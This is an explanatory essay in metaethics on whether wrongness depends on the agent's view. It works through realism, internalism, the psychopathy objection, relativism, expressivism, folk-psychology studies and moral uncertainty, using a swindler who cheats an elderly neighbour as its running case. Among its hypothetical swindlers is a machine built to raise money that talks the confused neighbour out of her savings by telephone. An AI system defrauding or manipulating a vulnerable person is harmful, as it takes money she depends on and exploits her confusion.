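# Can an act be wrong when the agent sees nothing wrong with it?

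## What is being asked when an agent sees nothing wrong with an act?

Philosophers disagree about whether an act's wrongness depends on how the agent sees it. The dispute belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. The hard cases are people with no moral motivation, above all psychopaths, whom clinicians describe as lacking empathy, remorse and guilt. Some philosophers think such people show that wrongness cannot depend on the agent's approval, since what they do to their victims is plainly wrong even if they see nothing wrong with it. Others conclude from the same cases that a moral demand does not apply to an agent it does not motivate.

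Take a man who talks a confused elderly neighbour out of her savings and sees nothing wrong with it. The description is too thin to judge by, because it fits several quite different swindlers:

- The mistaken swindler believes, wrongly, that his neighbour knew what she was doing and made him a gift.
- The clannish swindler learned as a child that cheating outsiders is fine, and his neighbour is an outsider.
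- The indifferent swindler says "it is wrong, and I don't care".
- The uncomprehending swindler knows that people go to prison for this sort of thing, but he cannot grasp what "wrong" means beyond "punished".
- The mechanical swindler is not a man at all. It is a machine that a company built to raise money, and it talked to the neighbour over the telephone.

The indifferent swindler only partly fits the description, since he sees that the act is wrong but not why that should stop him. The mistaken swindler has a false belief about his neighbour, and someone who showed him her medical records might get the money back. The records would not work on the clannish swindler, who may already know exactly how confused she was. It is hard to say even what the uncomprehending swindler would need to learn, and in the machine's case it is unclear whether there is anyone to see, or fail to see, anything.

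### Four questions about the swindler

People who argue about an agent who sees nothing wrong with an act tend to confuse four questions. Is the act wrong? Does the agent have a reason not to do it? Does the agent know it is wrong? Is the agent to blame?

Much of the confusion comes from the word "reason", which has two meanings. Lord and Plunkett (2017), in *Reasons internalism*, distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, which explain why someone did it. The swindler's motivating reason was that he wanted the money. The dispute is about whether he had a normative reason to leave it alone, such as that she needed it to pay for her care. From here on, "reason" means a normative reason.

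Whether the agent knows the act is wrong is also a separate question. If the wrongness of the swindle is a fact like any other, the clannish swindler can be ignorant of it, as he might be of his neighbour's age. The indifferent swindler appears to know that the swindle is wrong, but this knowledge doesn't affect what he does.

A person is blameworthy if it is fitting to resent or punish him for what he did. Suppose the mistaken swindler made his mistake honestly, after asking her twice whether she was sure. Many people would hesitate to resent him, but would still think that he ought not to have taken the money and should return it. Conversely, a man who sets out to cheat his neighbour but muddles the accounts and pays her exactly what he owes deserves some resentment for the payment, even though it was proper. So "nobody could fairly blame him" does not imply "he did nothing wrong", though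 the inference is tempting in the case of psychopaths.

### Realism and the two internalisms

Moral realism is the view that some acts are wrong as a matter of fact, whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this kind of independence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon, and would be even if everyone believed otherwise. It may also be worth $1,000, but that depends on us, because it would be worth less if we all valued it less. Realists think wrongness is like the diamond's composition, so the swindler's opinion of his act has no bearing on whether it is wrong.

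Philosophers reject moral realism in several ways. Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude or a plan rather than describing a fact. Error theorists hold that moral judgements are meant to describe facts, but that none of them is true because they presuppose a kind of authority that nothing has. Others accept that there are moral facts but think these depend on people's attitudes, as a diamond's price does.

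If moral facts do not depend on our minds, as realists hold, all of us could be mistaken about them, so realism does not guarantee that anyone can find out what is wrong. A realist can also think that different people have different duties. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who is both a relativist and a realist because they believe that different castes have different duties and that the universe simply is that way.

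For relativists who tie wrongness to somebody's values, whether the swindle was wrong depends on whose values count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes agent relativism, which applies the standards of the person who acts, from appraiser relativism, which applies the standards of whoever is judging. An agent relativist has to examine the clannish swindler's own code before calling the act wrong. Appraiser relativism, the more common position, gives the swindler's own judgment no special weight. It allows the neighbour's daughter to say truly that the swindle was wrong while the man's brother, who shares his upbringing, says truly that it was fine.

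Two further views share the name "internalism", and they are easy to confuse.

Judgement internalism is the claim that whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Stronger desires may override this motivation, and depression or weakness of will may defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) reports an argument for the claim from Michael Smith. If a woman protests outside an abortion clinic and a friend argues her out of the belief that abortion is wrong, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks judgement internalism best explains why motivation changes with judgement in this way. Externalists, who deny that moral judgement necessarily motivates, answer that a decent person also wants to do what is right, and that this desire explains the change just as well. They add that people differ widely in how much their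 moral judgements move them.

The indifferent swindler appears to be what philosophers call an amoralist, someone who judges acts wrong but is not moved at all by the judgement. Judgement internalists generally say that no such person is possible. Their usual explanation, which goes back to R. M. Hare, is that the apparent amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, without really judging the act wrong, as a convict might feign remorse to get a shorter sentence. If so, the indifferent swindler is either insincere or much closer to the uncomprehending one than he sounds.

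Reasons internalism is the claim that a person has a reason to act only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could move them to act. It applies even if nobody has judged anything. In an example that Lord and Plunkett borrow from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, Ronnie and Bradley are both invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it. The dancing gives Ronnie a reason to go but gives Bradley none, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things. Reasons internalists extend this explanation, in one form or another, to all reasons.

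The two internalisms may even be in tension. As Lord and Plunkett point out, many people think that judging someone else to have a reason to act is a kind of endorsement of the act. But if reasons internalism is true, the judgement that the swindler has a reason to stop is about his psychology, and it is not clear why such a judgement should amount to an endorsement or motivate the person who makes it.

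Bourget and Chalmers collected the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest edition. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 62% of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism accept or lean towards realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. On moral motivation, the question about judgement internalism, 41% of 1,429 respondents favour internalism and 39% externalism. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* adds that 12% are undecided and 6% find the question too unclear to answer. Its like-for-like comparison with the 2009 survey, which also counts those who skipped the question or did not know the issue, shows internalism falling from 35% to 30% and externalism rising from 30% to 33%.

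The survey had no question on reasons internalism. The nearest was on practical reason, where 31% of 888 respondents favoured a Humean view, roughly the family to which reasons internalism belongs. So a clear majority of the profession accepts realism, but there is no such majority for the views about motivation that people use to attack it. This is some evidence of which arguments philosophers find persuasive, though a poll cannot show that an argument fails.

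### The psychopathy objection

The case against saying that the swindle is wrong for every one of these agents can be put in four steps.

1. If an act is wrong for someone, that person has a reason not to do it. (This is moral rationalism.)
2. A person has a reason to act, or to hold back, only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could move them to do so. (This is reasons internalism.)
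3. There are agents whom no sound deliberation could move to hold back from the act.
4. So the act is not wrong for those agents.

The argument has three premises. If the act is wrong for him, he has a reason not to do it. If he has such a reason, sound deliberation could move him not to do it. Sound deliberation could not move him not to do it. Together these entail that the act is not wrong for him, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

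The objection applies only to a swindler who could think the whole thing through without error and still have no motivation to leave the money alone. Sound deliberation includes getting rid of false beliefs, so the mistaken swindler, who would be horrified to learn the truth, has a reason to leave the money alone even though he does not know it. The clannish swindler may have one too, if he has any feeling, such as pity or gratitude for his victim's past kindness, that clear thinking could extend to an outsider. A machine whose only goal is raising money seems an even purer example, if it can have reasons at all.

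Even a psychopath dislikes prison, so he may usually have a reason not to swindle his neighbour. But according to moral rationalism, an agent necessarily has a reason not to do what is wrong. To test this, we can suppose that the neighbour has no relatives, the bank has lost its records and the man knows he is safe. If the swindle is still wrong, moral rationalism requires that he have a reason other than fear of the police not to commit it.

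Lord and Plunkett distinguish a weak and a strong version of moral rationalism. The weak version says that where there is a moral reason, there is some normative reason. That is enough for the objection, since the man it describes has none. The strong version says that a decisive moral reason always brings a decisive normative reason with it. Combined with reasons internalism, it would excuse many more people than psychopaths. An ordinary man with heavy debts might be mildly fond of the neighbour he swindles. If the weight of a reason depends on the strength of the motive behind it, he has a real reason to spare her, but his debts outweigh it, so the swindle would not be wrong for him either. An objector who wants to make an exception only for psychopaths should therefore use the weak version.

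Of the first two steps, moral rationalism is easier to defend. Someone who tells the swindler "this is wrong, but there is no reason for you not to do it" seems to have taken back half of what he said. Reasons internalism needs more of a defence. Bernard Williams, who gave the debate its vocabulary, opened *Internal and external reasons* (1979) by observing that talk of someone's having a reason seems open to two readings. He defended the internal reading, on which a reason has to be something the person could actually act on. Lord and Plunkett set out several considerations in its favour. One is that a person's reasons are what he would be wrong to ignore by his own standards. Another relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can": if we ought to respond to our reasons, we must be able to. In the PhilPapers survey, 63% of those who answered the question accept or lean towards that principle.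 A third, from the philosopher Kate Manne, is that advice with no connection to what the other person cares about turns into browbeating.

In other cases, though, the agent's psychology seems not to matter. You have a reason to help someone in need when helping would require almost no sacrifice, whatever you want. A man who longs to spend his life counting blades of grass does not have a reason to do it just because he wants to. Many philosophers find such cases so convincing that they think reasons internalism is not a viable view. Internalists reply that the man may have a reason to count the grass, but one too slight to be worth mentioning.

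### The ways out

The psychopathy objection comes from a well-known older problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes a "Central Problem" behind much ethical theory since the 1940s. Three claims cannot all be true: that reasons depend on desires, that some acts are wrong for any agent whatever he wants, and that moral rationalism is correct. Each way of dealing with this conflict gives a reply to the objection.

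In 1972, Philippa Foot gave up moral rationalism, the view that if an act is wrong, the agent has a reason not to do it. Without that view, the swindle can be wrong even though the man has no reason to avoid it. But morality then loses its authority over him, in the sense that he could ignore it without overlooking any reason against what he did.

Those who reject reasons internalism hold that the neighbour's need is a reason for the swindler even if none of his motives could lead him to respond to it. They must then explain what it means for him to have a reason he could never act on.

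Step 3 can also be denied. Michael Smith argues that all agents, whatever desires they began with, would come to share the same desires if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their own. Christine Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion from an account of what practical rationality requires. If either is right, sound deliberation could move anyone, and a man who remains unmoved has not deliberated well enough. Richard Joyce replies that the desires a person has after deliberating depend on the ones he started with.

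The conclusion is a form of agent relativism. Gilbert Harman has defended a version of this view for judgements about what a person ought to do.

The remaining response is more drastic. J. L. Mackie and Joyce keep the link between wrongness and reasons, deny that any reason holds regardless of what a person wants, and conclude that nothing is wrong for anyone. Error theorists, like many realists, take it to be part of the concept of wrongness that if an act of this kind is wrong at all, it is wrong no matter what the agent cares about. So if the swindle is not wrong for the psychopath, as the four steps conclude, it is not wrong for a decent man or for anyone else.

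Realists reverse the argument about the same man. They start by denying step 4, holding that the swindle is wrong for him even though he doesn't care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with Hitler, for whom it was presumably wrong to order a genocide even if the order served some of his desires and frustrated none. If such men exist, it follows just as strictly that moral rationalism or reasons internalism is false. The dispute therefore depends on whether the verdict on the swindler is more secure than the general theory of reasons.

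The verdict is highly plausible, but it settles less than its supporters sometimes suppose. Lord and Plunkett warn that when we react to a case like this, we may be judging that the man is wicked or cruel, not that he has a reason to act differently. Someone who is certain that the swindle is wrong can still follow Foot and not reject reasons internalism. To use the swindler to refute reasons internalism, a realist must also show that an act's wrongness always gives the agent a reason not to do it. Lord and Plunkett also warn that we may not be imagining the agent whom the theory describes. It is easy to write "nothing could move him" and then picture a man who is suppressing ordinary feelings, and on anybody's view that man has a reason to stop. How closely real psychopaths match the man in step 3 is partly a matter for clinical evidence.

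## Does an agent's approval make an act permissible?

Simple subjectivism is the simplest way to let the agent's view of an act decide whether it is wrong. It holds that an act is wrong for someone just when that person disapproves of it. The swindler who took his neighbour's savings does not disapprove of what he did, so on this view it was not wrong for him. This conclusion requires no theory of reasons or deliberation.

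Many subjectivists now hold more complicated views, but Suikkanen explains in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* why the simple view is attractive. It requires nothing in the world beyond people's attitudes. It makes moral knowledge easy to get, since we only have to reflect on what we approve of. It also seems to explain why people mostly avoid what they think is wrong. If thinking an act wrong is thinking that I disapprove of it, and I am usually right about what I disapprove of, then I will usually be against doing what I think is wrong. But this explanation works only when the moral judgement is true. A man who falsely believes that he disapproves of swindling has no disapproval to hold him back, but false moral beliefs seem to motivate people just as well as true ones.

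### The infallibility argument

Critics of subjectivism usually complain that it makes people infallible. Suppose the swindler wonders beforehand whether it would be wrong to take the money. According to simple subjectivism, he is wondering whether he disapproves of taking it. He could misread his own feelings, but he could not be mistaken about what he owes his neighbour. While he is undecided, he does not yet disapprove, so taking the money is not wrong, and further thought could change that only by leading him to disapprove.

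If an agent's approval made an act permissible, he could make a wrong act right by changing his mind. A swindler who felt guilty could clear himself either by returning the money or by getting rid of the guilt, perhaps through hypnosis. A subjectivist can avoid this result by judging the act by the swindler's current attitudes, so that no later change of heart affects the verdict. But this doesn't solve the problem of the psychopath, who never disapproved of his act.

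A better repair is to judge acts by the attitudes a person would have if he were better informed, more coherent and more imaginative, rather than by his actual attitudes. People can then be mistaken about right and wrong. The mistaken swindler, who thinks the money was a gift, would disapprove of taking it if he saw the medical records, so he did wrong without knowing it. The clannish swindler might disapprove too if he vividly imagined being cheated himself. So the infallibility argument works only against versions of subjectivism that rely on actual attitudes. The psychopath is a harder case, because he might know all the facts, clearly imagine his neighbour's distress and still not mind. If such a man is possible, the improved subjectivism implies that he does nothing wrong, just as the simple version does.

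### Whose disapproval counts?

The neighbour finds out and tells the man that he was wrong to rob her. Under simple subjectivism, she cannot both be right and contradict him, whichever way we read "for someone" in the definition. If it refers to the person who acts, her complaint is about his attitudes, and it is false because he does not disapprove. If it refers to the person who judges, her complaint means only that she disapproves, which is true but which he never denied. He could then truthfully reply, "What you say is true, but it wasn't wrong."

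The distinction between agent and appraiser relativism also applies to individuals. In *The moral universalism-relativism debate*, Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler (2013) illustrate it with two women who have abortions, Susan, who is pro-choice, and Helen, who is pro-life. For an agent relativist, Susan's abortion is permissible and Helen's is not, whoever is judging, so two onlookers who disagree about Helen's cannot both be right. For an appraiser relativist, a pro-choice onlooker can truly call both abortions permissible and a pro-life onlooker can truly call both wrong. The worry that disagreement disappears is therefore a worry about appraiser relativism. The swindler's approval makes his act permissible, whoever is judging, only if agent relativism is true.

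Realists who bring up the psychopath are arguing against agent subjectivism. They say the swindle was wrong even though the man did not disapprove of it and never would have, so an act can be wrong without the agent's disapproval. This is a good argument. An agent subjectivist can avoid the conclusion only by denying that the swindle was wrong, and would need a better reason for denying it than the theory under dispute.

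If an agent's approval does not make an act permissible, then wrongness does not depend on that one person's attitudes. This does not prove realism, because wrongness could still depend on the attitudes of people in general, just as a diamond's price depends on what people in general will pay, whatever its owner thinks of it.

An agent relativist might judge the man by the standards of his culture rather than by his own attitudes. (Gilbert Harman's relativism is different, since it depends on the agent's motives and agreements.) On this view, a psychopath who grew up in an ordinary town acts wrongly when he breaks the town's standards, whatever he feels about them. But the clannish swindler does nothing wrong, because his clan approves of cheating outsiders. The clan could not be mistaken about this, and it could make a new kind of fraud right by getting used to it. A girl in the clan who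 says that outsiders deserve honest treatment would be mistaken until enough of her relatives agreed with her. The swindler may have followed his conscience, but it's hard to see why his fraud would become permissible because many other people share that conscience.

A relativist also has to say which culture counts as the agent's, since he belongs to a clan but lives in his neighbour's town. Suikkanen remarks that he himself belongs to the moral communities of Europeans, Finns, Brits, Brummies and academics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of cultural relativism add that cultures have many dissenting voices.

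Cultural relativism looks most plausible for customs. Herodotus described how the Greeks burned the bodies of their fathers while the Callatians ate theirs, both out of respect. A realist can accept that each people did right, because both peoples agree that one should honour the dead and differ only over how. The swindle can't be defended this way, because it was not a different custom for honouring a neighbour. According to Quintelier and colleagues, most relativists are moderate and think some moral judgements are true for everyone. A moderate relativist can count the condemnation of the swindle among these, in which case neither the swindler's approval nor his clan's makes the swindle permissible.

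Appraiser relativists avoid the argument from the psychopath, because the neighbour and her daughter can truly call the swindle wrong by their own standards. The drawback is that the man also speaks truly when he calls it fine. John MacFarlane and Max Kölbel developed newer versions of the view that reduce this drawback slightly. In these versions, the daughter asserts exactly what the man denies, so they contradict each other, but whether the assertion is true depends on the standards of whoever assesses it.

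Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, has a different objection, which he credits to Ronald Dworkin. He thinks relativism is a moral theory, like utilitarianism, and a bad one, because it makes right and wrong depend on something irrelevant. Whether Caligula's guards were right to kill him depends on what he would have done if he had lived and whether they could have stopped him another way, not on the opinion of somebody who hears about it two thousand years later. Similarly, the swindle was wrong because a confused woman lost the money she lived on, whether or not an onlooker disapproves.

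A relativist could reply that people's attitudes matter at a deeper level, because they explain why her loss matters. Sepielli answers that ordinary moral theories can have several levels too. Someone might think that acts are wrong when they break certain rules, and that these rules count because following them makes people better off. That would still be a moral theory. His argument seems right as far as it goes, but people who aren't realists can use it too. Sepielli jokes that critics could call his own view "not that different from expressivism".

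### "Wrong even if everyone approved"

Expressivists think that when the neighbour calls the swindle wrong, she is expressing her disapproval rather than reporting it as she might report a headache. The swindler has the opposite attitude, so the two disagree as people might about where to go on holiday, even if all their beliefs are compatible.

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, the best-known expressivists, argue that expressivists can consistently call an act wrong even in a world where nobody disapproves of it. Blackburn reads the sentence "the swindle would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" as a moral claim rather than a theory of what wrongness consists in. Someone who says it is imagining a world where everyone, including herself, approves of cheating confused old people, and she judges the cheating there by the attitudes she has now. She objects to it because the victims lose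 their savings, which they do in that world too. Someone who said "it would be fine if everyone approved" would be expressing a readiness to stop objecting to fraud once it became popular enough, and Blackburn would condemn that readiness on moral grounds.

Gibbard treats moral judgements as something like plans, and he gets the same result. People can plan for situations in which they will want something else. For example, a woman can decide in the afternoon not to drive home from a party, even if she will want to drive by midnight. Thinking that the swindle would be wrong even if I came to approve of it is, roughly, planning now not to swindle even in that case. An expressivist can therefore say, as firmly as a realist, that the swindle is wrong for the psychopath who sees nothing wrong with it.

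The objection is that this only borrows the realist's words. Sturgeon (1994), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, says some philosophers of this kind claim they can "mimic" whatever their opponents say about moral truth, and he doubts that they can. A realist who says the swindle would be wrong even if everyone approved means that something other than anyone's attitudes settles the matter, whereas an expressivist who says it tells us only how far his disapproval extends. The psychopath could say just as firmly that the swindle would be fine even if everyone condemned it. The expressivist can call him mistaken, but that only expresses his disapproval again, and nothing in his account of moral language favours one speaker over the other.

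Expressivists reply that an account of moral language is not meant to take sides in moral disputes. They say that asking whether it is true that the swindle was wrong is the same as asking whether it was wrong, and anyone who disapproves of it will say yes. This reply seems fair, because a realist explaining why the swindle was wrong will also talk about the neighbour and her savings.

Expressivists face a more technical difficulty that is harder to answer. Someone who hasn't decided whether a swindle was wrong can still say "if the swindle was wrong, he owes her an apology," so that sentence doesn't express disapproval of the swindle. Suikkanen counts such sentences as an advantage for subjectivists, who can treat them like any other combination of statements that are true or false. "Wrong even if everyone approved" also puts a moral word into a conditional, so expressivists need a general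 account of how moral words work in complex sentences before they can use it.

### What people say when researchers ask them

Philosophers often support realism by claiming that ordinary people believe in objective moral truths. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) reviews experiments that seemed to support this claim. In one, Shaun Nichols told people that John thinks it is okay to hit others just because you feel like it, and that Fred thinks it is not. About 78% said that one of the two was right and the other wrong, and the rest said that there was no fact of the matter.

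Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that the participants had been picturing two people much like themselves. They compare this to a question about the seasons. Anyone who denies that January is a winter month seems obviously mistaken, unless one remembers that January falls in summer in Australia. In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan, who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. The students read that a classmate thinks these acts are wrong and someone else thinks they are permissible. For some students, this other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial who cares nothing for love or friendship and wants the universe to contain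 more equilateral pentagons.

The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The same pattern appeared among 151 students in Singapore. It also appeared among 61 students in Charleston who each answered all three versions (5.2, 4.3 and 3.7), so people seem to judge the cases differently even when they can compare them.

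The students were not relativists about everything. When 88 students at Duke University considered disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon, their average agreement that one of the two must be incorrect was 3.3 for moral questions, such as whether a man may rob his employer, the Red Cross, to pay for a second holiday. It was 5.5 for questions such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew there in a helicopter. The students were also not just making allowances for the Mamilon's limited information. In a last study, 90 students agreed more that one of the two people must lack a good reason for his moral belief (4.4 on average) than that one of the beliefs must be incorrect (2.9).

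These results concern appraiser relativism, since the Pentar only judges Horace and does not kill anyone. In another study, 118 students read that the wrongdoers were either Americans or Algerians. The wrongdoers' nationality made no overall difference, but the identity of the judge still mattered. However, the students were not told that Algerians approve of killing ugly children, so the study did not test whether a killer's own approval would excuse him. Individual ratings also varied widely (the standard deviations were about 2 points in the first study), so an average near the middle of the scale does not mean that most students were undecided.

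Quintelier and colleagues tested whether an agent's approval of an act affects how people judge it. They described two ships on which an officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes. On one ship everybody thinks whipping is an appropriate punishment, and on the other nobody does. The first experiment had 991 participants, mostly from the United States and India. Seventeen percent condemned the whipping only on the ship where it went against the officer's own code, 37% condemned it on both ships, and 44% on neither.

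A second experiment, with 653 Americans, used clearer questions and added two stories. In one, two extraterrestrials kill their ugly children. One comes from a people who think murder is wrong, the other from a people who think it is permissible. In the other, two men each put their elderly parents in a good care home. One lives in a country where this is a son's duty, the other in a country where a son's duty is to take his parents in. The table shows the share of participants who accepted each act or, in the care home story, said that the son had done his duty.

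| Story | Act goes against the agent's code | Act fits the agent's code | Accepted only when it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipping, first experiment | 46% | 61% | 17% |
| Whipping, second experiment | 23% | 43% | 21% |
| Killing a child | 8% | 26% | 21% |
| Parents in a care home | 24% | 84% | 62% |

Participants in the second experiment also rated how wrong each act was on a four-point scale. Those who accepted the whipping only when it fitted the officer's code rated the whipping that did not fit the code 0.97 points worse on average. Among those who condemned both whippings, the difference was 0.11 points.

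The extraterrestrial who kills his child and sees nothing wrong with it is very similar to the agent in this dispute. About a quarter of the participants excused him, but some of them may not be agent relativists. Quintelier and colleagues suggest that some participants thought of the killer as a judge of his own act and meant only that he considered it permissible.

The other stories are harder to interpret because the victims share the code. On a ship where everyone believes in whipping, the drunken sailor presumably does too, and in a country where sons take in their parents, the parents probably expect a room. People may have been responding to what these victims accepted or expected, whereas the swindler's neighbour had accepted nothing of the kind.

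Quintelier and colleagues also asked whether an onlooker's statement that each act was permissible, or that the son had done his duty, was true. They varied the onlooker's code so that it always conflicted with the agent's. In the second experiment, 20% of the answers about whipping followed the agent's code and 12% followed the onlooker's. The figures were 22% and 27% for the killings, and 64% and 4% for the care home. So neither kind of relativism is clearly more popular.

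Other studies also found mixed views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more likely to treat robbery as an objective matter than abortion, and more likely to treat any issue that way if they feel strongly about it or think most people agree on it. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) discusses a study by Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely, who linked relativist answers to the personality trait of openness to experience. Some researchers conclude that many people are objectivists about some moral issues and relativists about others.

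It is also unclear what such answers measure. Someone who denies that one of two judges must be wrong might be a relativist, but might also think that moral claims are neither true nor false. Beebe's *Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* defends many of the existing questions and argues that widespread acceptance of relativism best explains the answers. Other people may be thinking about the impression they make. In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), Moss et al. found that people see relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists. Participants changed their answers when asked to answer in a way that would please someone who agreed or disagreed with them, but merely telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect.

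The encyclopedia cites work by David Rose and Shaun Nichols suggesting that wanting to punish someone makes people more inclined to treat the wrong as objective. Few people provoke that wish more than a psychopath who robs a confused old woman and feels nothing. If our certainty that his act is wrong whatever anyone thinks comes partly from wanting to see him punished, it is weaker evidence for realism than it seems.

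## Is there a sense of "wrong" that follows the agent's own beliefs?

What an agent ought to do more plausibly depends on his beliefs than on whether he approves of the act. Nobody can act on facts he doesn't have, and we usually judge decisions by what the person knew at the time. Philosophers therefore distinguish two senses of "ought". What someone objectively ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not he knows them, while what he subjectively ought to do depends on how things look to him. "Wrong" has the same two senses, so an act can be wrong in one sense but not the other.

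### The doctor with three drugs

The standard example is Frank Jackson's 1991 story about a doctor. Smith, in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, also credits Donald Regan, who used a similar case in 1980. In the version in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), the doctor is Susan and her patient, Greg, has either condition A or condition C. She thinks the two equally likely and has no way of finding out more. Drug A completely cures condition A but kills anyone who has condition C, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost cures him whichever condition he has.

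Suppose, for illustration, that a complete cure is worth 100, an almost complete one 90, and death 0.

| | Greg has condition A (50%) | Greg has condition C (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug B | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

In fact Greg has condition C, so the best thing Susan could do is give him drug C. But as far as she can tell, drug C has an even chance of killing him, so it would be reckless to give it to him and she ought to choose drug B.

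Susan knows that drug B is not the best of the three, because one of the others would cure Greg completely, but she can't tell which one. Each of those two has an even chance of being the objectively right choice, and drug B has no chance. She subjectively ought to give him drug B anyway, because what she subjectively ought to do also depends on how bad the mistakes would be. On these numbers, she should switch to drug C only if she becomes more than 90% sure that Greg has condition C.

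An act can also be wrong in one sense and not the other when the agent is sure of herself. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Elizabeth Harman (2015) describes a woman called Anne who gives her dying husband a poison that she has every reason to believe is the cure. She should not have given it to him in the objective sense, though she should have in the subjective sense. The mistaken swindler is in Anne's position if he took reasonable care to find out whether the money was a gift. In his case, a realist has no reason to deny that there is a legitimate sense of "wrong" that follows the agent's beliefs.

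### From facts to morals

The clannish swindler knows the facts about his neighbour but is mistaken about morality. It is much less clear that what he ought to do depends on his moral beliefs.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that moral uncertainty should affect our decisions much as uncertainty about facts does. In their second case, Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would either save the woman but leave her at half her healthy level of welfare (50) or restore the chimpanzee to full health (100). If Susan splits the dose, both will live, each with a welfare of 49. She is certain that an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare in it, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

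| | Chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing (50%) | It counts fully (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

On either moral view, splitting the dose is slightly wrong. But each of the other choices has an even chance of being very wrong, so there seems to be a sense in which Susan ought to split it. This must be a different sense of "ought" from the one the two moral views are about. Otherwise her conclusion would contradict both views and she would have to give them up, which she plainly doesn't have to do.

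Averages like these require a common scale, which is often hard to find. Elizabeth Harman gives the example of someone torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism who could push one person in front of a train to save five. To take an average, the person deciding would have to know whether letting five people die is as bad according to utilitarianism as killing one is according to Kantianism.

We don't need a scale to judge the clannish swindler's case. Suppose a cousin has been arguing with him, and he is now 10% confident that cheating outsiders is seriously wrong and 90% confident that it is permissible but not a duty. Leaving the money alone is permissible on both views, while taking it risks a serious wrong, so even by his own moral beliefs he ought to leave it alone. This conclusion fails only if he is certain that the fraud is permissible, or thinks he has a duty to his clan to commit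 it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord doubt that such certainty is often justified. They cite research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. This gives the swindler a reason not to be certain, but he may be certain anyway.

### Does thinking so make it so?

Elizabeth Harman's main objection is that if what we subjectively ought to do follows our moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a dreadful moral view does as he subjectively ought when he acts on it. She also holds that people are blameworthy only for doing what they subjectively should not. It would follow that Max, who works for the Mafia and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's finances, is blameless. Harman finds this incredible, though she admits that philosophers disagree about whether a false moral view excuses the person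 who acts on it.

Harman instead holds that what a person subjectively ought to do usually depends on his beliefs about the facts and on the moral truth, whatever he believes about morality. She imagines a father, Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, he is 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If that wrong would be grave enough, moral caution would lead him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, because he knows that refusing would treat her worse than her brother just for being female. On this view, the clannish swindler subjectively ought to leave the money alone, because he knows he would be taking a confused woman's savings.

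Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* (2014) defends a similar position by comparing two risks. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure, but not certain, that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener rather than arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in the story, that it is permissible, though she still has some doubt. Carla would be wrong to use the bottle, because she might poison someone. Martha knows what her steak involves, and she does not value the cow's interests above her dinner. Her only motive for ordering tofu would be to avoid doing wrong, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson follows Michael Smith in thinking this motive unattractive, a kind of moral fetishism, because a good person who dives into a river does it to save a drowning child rather than to do the right thing.

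MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a good person can care about both. They add a case in which someone must choose between two buttons, knowing only that one is right on every moral view she takes seriously and the other is wrong on one of them. Pressing the safe one would hardly be fetishistic. This case is weaker than it looks, because Harman can explain a similar one without appealing to moral uncertainty. If an adviser with sound moral views warns you that a button may be gravely wrong to press, you have learned that pressing it may kill somebody, which is a risk like Carla's.

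A better reason to doubt the charge of fetishism is that the clannish swindler may not care about outsiders at all. In that case, a wish to do right, whatever that turns out to be, could be the only thing that would make him listen to his cousin.

Weatherson's argument seems stronger when he compares how people should feel once they learn of their mistakes. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, but the restaurant has had a bad delivery and the spouse falls ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, sincerely thinks it proper to save for his son's education and not for his daughter's, so she can't afford college. When Hannah finds out, she should feel sorry for her spouse but has no reason to reproach herself. Hannibal should feel ashamed, and acting on his beliefs is not much of an excuse.

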